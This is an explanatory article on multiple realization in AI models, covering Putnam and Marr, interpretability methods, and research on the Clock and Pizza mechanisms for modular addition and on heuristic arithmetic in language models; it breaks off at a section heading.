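# One Capability, Several Mechanisms: Do AI Models with Equal Scores Share a Property?

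## What it means for one capability to have several mechanisms

Two AI models can reach the same score on a test in different ways. Suppose a researcher gives two neural networks (programs built from many simple numerical units, whose connection strengths, or weights, are learned from examples) the same thousand sums of two-digit numbers, and each gets 980 right. The first network adds much as people do on paper, starting with the ones, carrying if necessary, and then adding the tens. The second rounds both numbers to the nearest ten, adds the rounded numbers and corrects for the rounding, so that 47 + 38 becomes 50 + 40 − 5. Most people would say that both networks can add, but it is much less clear whether "can add" names one property they share or is a common label for several different ones.

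The answer matters in practice because people use such labels to predict what a model will do. Someone who reads that a model can add will expect correct answers on sums that nobody has tested, and that expectation may be safe if the model uses one procedure and unsafe if it uses another. Philosophers have debated a question of the same form since the 1960s, mostly about pain and hunger in animals with very different brains. Neural networks add new cases to this debate and, unlike an octopus's brain, they let an experimenter record the numbers inside them, change any of those numbers and run the network again.

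### Capability, mechanism, realizer and algorithm

A *capability*, such as being able to add, is reliable success on a class of tasks under stated conditions. A *mechanism* is the organised set of internal parts and operations that a particular model uses to produce its answers. A mechanism that produces a capability in a given system is a *realizer* of that capability, so the carrying machinery in the first network and the rounding machinery in the second are two realizers of addition. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure, described independently of the hardware or weights that carry it out.

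Mechanisms and algorithms are easily confused. Column addition is an algorithm that a child, a clerk and a network can all follow. The units that handle the carry in one network are part of that network's mechanism only. Two networks could therefore run the same algorithm through different mechanisms, with different units performing the steps. Deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm takes separate formal tests.

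Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision, introduced the now standard way to separate these things. He distinguished three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

The top level covers what the register computes and why. The register computes addition, which takes a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. Addition is the right operation because it matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods on the counter should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that this "why" is as much a part of Marr's top level as the function itself, and that finding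 it requires looking outside the machine, at the environment in which it is used.

The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the algorithm it uses to add them. Registers generally use ordinary decimal digits, adding the least significant first and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The representation matters because multiplication is easy with Arabic numerals and very awkward with Roman ones. The bottom level is the physical device. As Marr points out, a child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors.

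On this scheme, the two networks in the opening example agree at the top level, at least roughly, but differ at the middle one. A copy of the first network on a different make of chip would differ from the original only at the bottom level, and hardly anyone would say it adds differently. So the interesting cases of one capability with several mechanisms mostly involve different algorithms. The networks' agreement at the top level may be only rough because each missed twenty sums, possibly not the same twenty. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail very differently when someone pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm as an account of human depth perception, mainly because of evidence from perceptual experiments, but kept their theory of what the visual system had to compute.

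### What it takes for a model to have a capability

AI researchers usually define capabilities by behaviour. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal version. Let *m* score a model *M* on a question *q* put to it in a prompt *p*. The capability is present if the average score over many questions and prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(M; q, p)\,] \geq \tau,$$

stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test questions. A single failure does not count against it, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or a fault in reading off the answer. Neither definition contains a condition on how the model arrives at its answers.

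Harding and Sharadin (2024) give the fullest philosophical treatment in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Their view is roughly that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the quotation marks are theirs). A model "tries" to add, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This doesn't require anything as rich as a will or an intention. On the full definition, a model is able to add if there are some background conditions (such as a way of phrasing the prompt, or a setting for how the model picks its words) under which, reliably and across many sums, it gets the sum right whenever it tries to add.

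One proposed test of whether a model is trying checks how its answers respond to changes in the question. If the model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". The test is meant to rule out success by coincidence. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything also gets 23 + 34 right, but its answer does not change when the numbers do. The evaluator discards answers that fail the test and measures reliability on the rest.

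Both networks in the opening example pass. If 47 is changed to 48, each produces a new total, although one carries and the other rounds. Harding and Sharadin's running example supports the same conclusion. In it, a man named Kevin appears to tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries but is really sorting them by condition. He cannot detect forgeries if the two ways of sorting merely happen to agree on the vases in front of him, but Harding and Sharadin think it fair to say that he could if some rule of thumb gave him the right answer on every vase, because he would be detecting them by using the rule.

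The account requires nothing of the mechanism except that its success not be due to luck or coincidence. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not settle what best explains an output, and that an investigator may then have to intervene on the model's internal states to find out which task it is performing. They also allow an evaluator to include an internal condition in the definition of success, but that requirement comes from the evaluator, not from the account. On their account, the carrying network and the rounding network can both add, which leaves open whether they thereby share one property.

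### Putnam's thesis

In what philosophers call *multiple realization*, different lower-level mechanisms produce the same higher-level property in different systems. Hilary Putnam made the classic argument for it in a 1967 paper, "Psychological Predicates", which most people now read under its later title, *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975). He was arguing against the theory that mental states are brain states, in the way that water is H₂O.

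Consider what the theory requires, Putnam wrote. Its defender must find a physical-chemical state that a creature's brain is in whenever the creature feels pain, and only then. It has to be a possible state of a mammal's brain, a reptile's and an octopus's, and of the brain of any extraterrestrial that can suffer. It must also be impossible in any creature that cannot. Putnam granted that such a state might exist. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with nearly identical structures, and perhaps evolution converges on pain as well. But the theory covers every mental state, so a single exception would sink it. If hunger, for instance, goes with one physical state in a mammal and another in an octopus, the theory is false, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that someone could find such a case. He dismissed the repair of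 joining the two states with an "or" and calling the result one physical state. (Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim later built opposing arguments about scientific kinds on this point.)

Putnam used the argument to motivate a rival theory, functionalism, on which pain is a functional state of the whole organism. Such states can be described by a table that gives, for each internal state and each set of sensory inputs, the probabilities of the next state and of the organism's movements. An organism is in pain when it is in a state with the right place in such a table, whatever the state is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* notes that when Putnam argued against the brain-state theory, he wrote of physical "correlates" of pain and did not mention realization. The notion of realization came in with functionalism, as the relation between an abstract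 description and a concrete system whose states are related to one another as the description specifies.

Putnam's account of pain applies only imperfectly to the two adding networks, with "can add" in place of "is in pain". On his theory, the octopus and the mammal are in the same state because they share a functional organisation. The two networks are organised differently, since a table that includes a carry describes only the first. A coarser table, listing only questions and answers, would describe both, but then saying that they share a property means little more than saying that they give the same answers. Putnam regarded similar behaviour as a reason to suspect similar organisation, and as a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. For these networks, even the inference to similar organisation fails. His later view fits them better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia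 of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, by 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism, partly on the ground that systems in different computational states can have the same mental state.

Philosophers also distinguish possible cases from actual ones. According to the philosopher Carrie Figdor, "multiple realizability" commonly covers both possible cases, such as extraterrestrials, and actual ones, while "multiple realization" covers only actual ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, metaphysicians have concentrated on possible cases because a bare possibility is enough to block the claim that pain is identical to some brain state, whereas philosophers guided by the cognitive sciences have looked for actual cases.

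Actual cases of multiple realization, in which different mechanisms produce the same capability, are harder to establish than one might expect. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a candidate, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees rely on mushroom bodies, which are quite different structures. He also reports a disputed case in which experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics reply that they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. If the sceptics are right, the ferrets had neither quite the same capability as ordinary ferrets nor an entirely different mechanism. Anyone claiming a case in AI must likewise show that the capability is the same and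 that the mechanisms differ. Polger and Shapiro, in *Evidence and Modality*, hold that a lack of evidence for actual multiple realization should also make it harder, not easier, to show that it is possible.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, suggest that artificial networks could turn multiple realizability from a speculative possibility about minds into an empirical reality. They also reject the inference, which many people have drawn from Putnam, that those who study the mind can ignore the hardware if a mental state does not depend on any particular kind. In their example, chess can be played with carved pieces, on a screen or with coconuts in the sand, and a player who knows the rules need not care which. Someone trying to work out the rules by watching would care, because eight front-row pieces of the same size and shape are a strong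 hint that all eight move alike. A researcher studying a trained network is in the same position as that observer, since nobody wrote down the network's procedure.

### Looking inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which become the input to the next layer. Researchers use several methods to find out what these numbers do, and the methods support different conclusions.

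A *probe* is a small separate model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read some fact off the activations. For 47 + 38, the fact might be that adding the units digits produces a carry. If the probe does well on problems it was not trained on, the activations contain that information in readable form, but the network may not use it. A complex probe can also compute the carry from the digits itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network.

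*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes or neutralises the component, for example by fixing its output at zero or at its average over many inputs, and checks what the model can no longer do. If accuracy falls sharply on sums with a carry but holds up on the others, the component matters for carrying, though the test doesn't show what it contributes. Zeroing a component may also give later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation, so the failure may come from that disturbance rather than the loss of a function. And if the network has a backup route to the answer, a researcher can remove an important component and see no change.

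In *activation patching*, a more delicate method, the researcher runs the network on 23 + 34 and on 23 + 44, then repeats the first run while replacing one component's activations with those from the second. If the answer changes from 57 to 67, that component transmits information that determines the tens digit. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the information affects the output. But a component that calculates the tens digit would give the same result as one that passes it along. The finding also depends on the inputs chosen. Neither of these sums involves a carry, so the experiment doesn't test carrying.

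With enough such experiments a researcher can propose a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components that by itself reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a task. The measure of success is *faithfulness*. One common version ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{ablated}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{ablated}}},$$

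where the three scores belong to the circuit alone, the network with all the relevant components ablated, and the intact network. If the intact network scores 98%, the ablated one 2% and the circuit 90%, faithfulness is 88/96, or about 0.92. A high figure shows that the circuit is enough to get most of the performance, on those inputs and with that style of ablation. It does not show that the circuit is the only one that would do, and since it is an average, the circuit may still go wrong on sums that the full network gets right.

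To tell the carrying network from the rounding network, a researcher needs an intervention that should affect their answers differently. Suppose probes find a trace of the carry in both networks. If the researcher overwrites it to indicate a carry where there was none, the carrying network's answer should rise by ten. The rounding network's answer should stay the same, because its carry is a by-product that the calculation doesn't use.

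### Inputs like the training data and inputs unlike them

A simpler way to tell the two networks apart is to give them harder sums. Researchers call inputs *in-distribution* when they come from the same range and mixture as the training examples, and *out-of-distribution* when they do not. An in-distribution input can still be new. If a network was trained on half of all two-digit sums, the other half are new but in-distribution, while a five-digit sum, or one written out in words, is out-of-distribution.

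Training rewards correct answers on the training examples, whatever mechanism produces them, so agreement between two networks on familiar inputs is weak evidence that they work alike. Longer numbers make the two algorithms harder in different ways. Column addition has to carry across more digits, while rounding to the nearest ten leaves a sum of round numbers that is itself hard to compute. If the networks begin to fail on different problems, there is reason to suspect that they use different algorithms. This is hardly proof, because two networks can share an algorithm and differ only in how well they read long strings of digits.

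A claim about what a model can do therefore has to specify the range of inputs it covers. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a model that has memorised its answers lacks the general ability but has a specific one in any setting where it has already seen every question it is given. In the same way, Kevin could earn his living at an auction house that only handled vases he already knew. The carrying network and the rounding network can both add two-digit numbers. Whether both can add five-digit numbers is a separate question, and their equal scores on the two-digit test are little evidence about it.

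## Modular addition in small networks

The carrying network and the rounding network are invented examples. Their nearest real counterparts are small networks that learn modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the *modulus*. On a clock, the modulus is 12, and six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

Modular addition is useful here because researchers can test a network on every possible sum. Most of the experiments use a modulus of 59, which gives only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums. Two networks that get them all right certainly have the same capability, but it is harder to say whether they also have the same mechanism. In 2023 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described two mechanisms, the Clock and the Pizza. By the end of 2025 another group, based mainly at McGill University, had concluded that the two are the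 same mechanism.

### The Clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues described the first mechanism in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. As *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts, it saw only 30% of the sums in training and ended up answering the other 70% perfectly. (*Grokking* is the name for generalisation that arrives long after a network has memorised its training examples.)

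The network first converts each number into an *embedding*, a list of learned values. After training, these values arrange the numbers around circles. Each circle has a *frequency* *k*, which is a whole number, and the number *a* sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and *p* is the modulus. On a clock face, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1, so each number is 30° further round than the last. With *k* = 5, it would be 150° further round.

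Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the algorithm the Clock and set it out in three steps. The network places *a* and *b* on the circle, adds their angles, and compares the result with the angle of every candidate answer *c*. Each candidate receives a score, or *logit*,

$$Q_{abc}^{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

and the highest score wins. For 8 + 6 on the clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and the number at 60° is 2. So 2 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the far side of the face, scores −1.

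Adding the angles is the hard step because the embeddings hold coordinates, not angles. The network needs the identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its counterpart for the sine, both of which multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. For 8, at (−0.5, −0.87), and 6, at (−1, 0), the identities give (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2. Most parts of a network multiply their inputs only by fixed weights, never by each other. The exception in a transformer is *attention*, which moves information between positions in the input and calculates from the input how much weight each position gets. Zhong and colleagues took attention to be the source of the multiplication.

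One circle is rarely enough. With a modulus of 59 and *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, a gap that a little noise could close. The network therefore adds the scores from several circles. With *k* = 17, the neighbours score only −0.24, but the answers seven places away score nearly as high as the right one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes these as parallel computations that are unambiguous only when combined.

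### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever the numbers are. These networks cannot use attention to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. They still learned the task perfectly, and their embeddings also formed circles.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead of adding their angles, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. For 8 + 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. For 3 + 11, which also makes 2, it lies at 30°, directly across the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre. Each of the other eleven answers has its own line, and together the lines divide the circle into the thin slices that give the algorithm its name.

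To get from the line to the answer, the network doubles the angle. Twice 30° is 60°, and twice 210° is 420°, which is 60° again, so both midpoints lead to 2. Doubling an angle normally takes multiplication too, but absolute values give a good approximation, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for these networks to produce. Their hidden units are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and two ReLUs facing opposite ways add up to an absolute value. In the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues give, the midpoint for 8 + 6 becomes (0.32, 0.61). That is an angle of about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 2. Trained networks use a more elaborate combination to the same effect. The resulting logit is

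$$Q_{abc}^{\text{Pizza}} = |\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second is the Clock's logit. For 8 + 6, the distance is 0.87, so the answer 2 scores 0.87, and 1 and 3 score 0.75. The right answer still scores highest, by a slightly smaller margin than on the Clock.

The margin disappears for opposite numbers. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are half a turn apart, so their midpoint is the centre, the first factor is cos 90° = 0, and all twelve candidates score zero. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, so no later calculation on that circle can distinguish the three sums, whose answers are 8, 10 and 0. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close enough to cause errors.

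Using several circles largely solves this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. For two numbers that differ by 10, with a modulus of 59, the first factor is 0.03 on a circle of frequency 3 and 0.93 on a circle of frequency 17. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their Pizza network's embeddings to one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

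### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network answer correctly, so their answers can't show that they use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues devised two measures that can. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how a logit changes when the first number's embedding moves slightly with how it changes when the second's does. In the Pizza, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so it makes no difference which one moves. In the Clock, the embeddings are multiplied, so the effect of moving *a* depends on where *b* is. On a scale where 100% is perfect symmetry, the network with constant attention scored 99.37% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33.36%.

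*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on the distance between the two numbers being added. It is the typical spread of this logit among sums with the same distance, divided by its spread among all sums. In the Pizza algorithm, the logit should depend on distance, which would give a low score. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

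They also compared the formulas with the logits, after reducing the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. For each of three circles, the Pizza formula accounted for just over 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The reduced network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the two numbers, as expected from the problem with opposite pairs. The ordinary network's accuracy did not vary with distance.

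Finally, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that blended constant and ordinary attention. An *attention rate* sets the blend, from 0 for constant attention to 1 for ordinary attention. As the rate rose, the networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention rates. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers, on which the Pizza relies, more than it strengthens attention. Every network in this comparison had 100% accuracy on the sums held back for testing, so accuracy did not reveal the switch.

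The comparison covers only networks with circular embeddings, which most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained did not have. About 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the question of how these networks work for later study.

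### Approximate cosets

The first sign that Clock and Pizza were less distinct came from work on Pizza networks. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks with constant attention and worked out how the ReLUs double the angle. Each unit in effect supplies the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral proportional to the Clock's logit. But when they fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula for only 86%.

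The difference comes from weaker signals at twice each main frequency. Doubling the frequency brings numbers on opposite sides of the circle together, so 1 and 7, which are half a turn apart when *k* = 1, coincide when *k* = 2. The doubled signal raises the right answer's score where the Pizza's is close to zero and lowers it a little where the Pizza's is highest, so the score varies less with distance. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed circles at double frequency, but thought they contributed little to the final answers. Their single-circle test removed these circles, which would explain why the Pizza formula fitted so well in that test.

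*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) then proposed a single description for all these networks. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, each pair of remainders matches exactly one number in this range. Each list is a *coset*, here a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed amount.

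The response of a hidden unit in these networks rises and falls in a wave as the input number increases, and it can be the same for every member of a coset. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. A unit that follows this wave is sensitive only to the remainder on division by 6, so it responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and 18. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly. But a wave of frequency 11 still takes the values 1, 0.996, 0.98 and 0.96 at 0, 6, 12 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call a set whose members get such similar responses an *approximate coset*.

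McCracken and colleagues' approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm picks a few frequencies at random. For each one, units respond to approximate cosets containing the answer, and the algorithm adds up the results. The right answer scores well on every frequency, while wrong answers score well on some and badly on others. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by a tenth of the right answer's score, with a probability of at least 95%.

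The evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In the first layer of both Clock and Pizza networks, simple waves fit nearly all the units well. In many of the networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the units with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although fitting the later layers of transformers required a more complicated wave. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that share a factor with the modulus and so give exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

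This is a claim about an abstract procedure. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search method that one programmer implements with a list and another with a queue, and they call the earlier findings "different realizations of one algorithmic template". The template is broad enough to cover both one-layer networks without trainable embeddings, which use all 29 frequencies available at a modulus of 59, and networks with trainable embeddings, which use a handful. It would not cover a memorised table of sums, so the claim has content. Someone could accept the claim and still hold that the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms, and even different algorithms, depending on how much detail they count as part of an algorithm.

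### The disc and the torus

In December 2025, largely the same group examined the lower-level difference in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the first-layer units by frequency and recorded each unit's value before the ReLU for all 3,481 sums. For each frequency, every sum is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the points together form a shape.

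If the network has already added the angles, as the Clock requires, the points should form a circle, with all sums that have the same answer at the same point. If it has added the two positions, the points should fill a flat disc, like the Pizza's midpoints. If it has kept the two positions separate, the points should form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, because locating a point takes two independent angles, one for *a* and one for *b*.

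Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, for units whose responses follow simple waves, the shape depends on which inputs each unit responds to most strongly. If each unit peaks at the same value for both numbers, the shape is a disc, and if the two peaks are independent, it is a torus. Under the theorem's assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot occur at this stage.

They then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. Both contained the disc, with two dimensions capturing more than 99% of the variation. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly to numbers that were close together, a dependence on distance that had been used to identify the Pizza. A network that received the two embeddings *concatenated*, or joined end to end, formed a torus instead, with four dimensions each capturing about a quarter of the variation.

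To check that these networks were typical, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded where every unit was most active. The results for constant and trainable attention were nearly identical. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Clock networks resembled Pizza networks internally, and Yip and colleagues had already found that the final scores of the two are similar.

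The match is not perfect. The table gives the statistical distance between designs on three measures, where 0 means identical distributions.

| Measure | Constant v. trainable attention | Constant attention v. concatenated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Where units are most active | 0.034 | 0.199 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.208 | 1.226 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.775 | 1.350 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two attention designs as very close on every measure. That description fits the first row but is hard to reconcile with the last, even though the gap of 0.775 in gradient symmetricity is the smallest between any two of the four designs. They also report that, with trainable attention, some first-layer units carry an additional signal that depends directly on *a* + *b*. Attention seems to perform a little of the multiplication the Clock requires, but not enough to make the network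 a Clock.

The networks with concatenated inputs differ more, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count them as a further form of the same solution. They argue that all the designs approximate the same map in different ways. Modular addition takes a pair of positions on a circle, which is a point on a torus, to a single position on a circle. Adding the coordinates for *a* to those for *b* projects the torus onto the disc.

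But the projection loses information, because the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) fall on the same point on the disc and remain apart on the torus. A network that keeps the torus can therefore handle opposite pairs, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find that its units, taken together, respond about equally to all pairs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) later prove that the accuracy of networks with independent peaks becomes perfect as the number of units grows. If modular addition does offer two mechanisms for one capability, the disc and the torus are better candidates than the Clock and the Pizza.

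Other researchers have been slow to adopt the new account. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still presents the Clock and the Pizza as distinct solutions that different architectures converge to. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both as proof that the task has several algorithmic solutions, but also cites the work that unifies them. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described the network that Nanda and colleagues studied as a Clock. Work on large language models also still uses the name "Clock", and some of these models appear to add in a similar way.

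### Networks that combine shuffles

A parallel dispute concerns networks that learn to combine the 120 possible shuffles of five cards. Given two shuffles, the network must find the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians treat both this task and modular addition as multiplication in a *group*, a set of operations that can be combined and undone.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group, with the Clock as a special case. It represents each shuffle by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a candidate *c*, the network multiplies the matrices of *a*, *b* and the reverse of *c*, then adds up the diagonal of the result. The total is greatest when *c* is correct. For modular addition, the matrices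 are rotations and the total is twice the Clock's logit. Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learn this algorithm, but found only mixed evidence that different networks learn the same version.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, a typical unit checks one fact about the outcome, such as whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. That happens only if the first shuffle moves the card to the place from which the second shuffle fills place 1. The unit assigns the five possible intermediate places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value for one shuffle from the value for the other. A result of zero means the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together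 they identify any of the 120 shuffles. The shuffles for which one such fact holds form a coset.

Over 99% of the units in their networks fitted this pattern to some degree. When they removed the units that did not fit, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from one trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the exchange to show that even experts disagree about what a model has learned.

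In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the two accounts. They found that each side had described individual units correctly but not how the units work together. The missing structure is a small set of points that the matrices only rearrange among themselves, as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A unit built on such a set has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues had noticed.

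Wu and colleagues tested explanations more strictly than the usual interventions do. They turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. If an explanation captures how the network works, the guarantee should be close to the true accuracy and quicker to compute than a full check. Across 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, and computing the guarantee took about a third as long as a full check. Wu and colleagues grant that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices that may be too pessimistic. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network they knew the coset account could not fit.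 The results were similar to the original ones, so those interventions had been weak evidence for the coset account.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use approximate cosets for every group, from modular addition to shuffling. This conjecture relies on the coset account, so the gaps that Wu and colleagues found in that account make the conjecture less secure.

In the shuffling dispute, there seemed at first to be two mechanisms because researchers had described the same kind of network in two ways. But the networks themselves may vary too. Wu and colleagues studied 100 networks with the same design and task, whose average accuracy over every possible pair of shuffles was 100%. They claim to understand only about half of these networks. Many of the others departed from the structure they had described. Some lacked some of the units it requires, and others had weights that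 did not line up as they should under that description.

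## Two-number addition in language models

The small networks of the last section learned only modular sums. A language model learns to predict the next *token* (a word, part of a word or a number) in ordinary text, and learns addition in the process. Two research groups have looked for the mechanism in largely the same models. In October 2024, one concluded that the models add using a large collection of rules of thumb, with no algorithm for addition. Four months later, the other concluded that the models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotation.

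Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two open models with six to seven billion weights, along with versions of Meta's Llama 3. These models read a number such as 226 as a single token and write the answer as a single token, so they have to produce all its digits at once.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama3-8B solves problems such as "226 − 68 =", and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching, replacing activations with those from other problems, such as 21 + 17. A few attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. The *MLP* layers, which alternate with the attention layers and consist of thousands of individual neurons, do the rest of the computation at that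 position. A probe could read the answer only there, from about halfway through the model's 32 layers. The circuit formed by these heads and MLP layers had an average faithfulness of 0.96 over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Only about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. Each typically responds to a simple numerical pattern, and many also raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers with a 5 in the tens place. No single neuron determines the answer, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

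Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics and sort them into types. Some concern a numerical range, some the remainder on division by a small number, and some a pattern of digits. Others apply when the two numbers are equal. Another type, found only in division, favours a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. The researchers counted a neuron as implementing a rule if the rule covered more than 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one rule.

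To test whether the rules produce the model's answers, the researchers removed all the neurons belonging to one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other problems. They argue that the drop is only partial because several other rules also support each answer, and because some neurons do not activate on problems where they should. In a second test, they took one problem at a time and removed neurons from several of the rules that apply to it. This hurt performance far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that do not apply.

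Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had, on average, more heuristic neurons associated with them than problems it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain its mistakes. Together, however, those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller boost. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a robust algorithm or memorising every sum. They acknowledge a weakness in their method, which is that they drew up the list of rules themselves after looking at plots of neuron activity. A neuron can fit the description "answers ending in 5" even if a different description would better explain its behaviour.

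### Numbers on a helix

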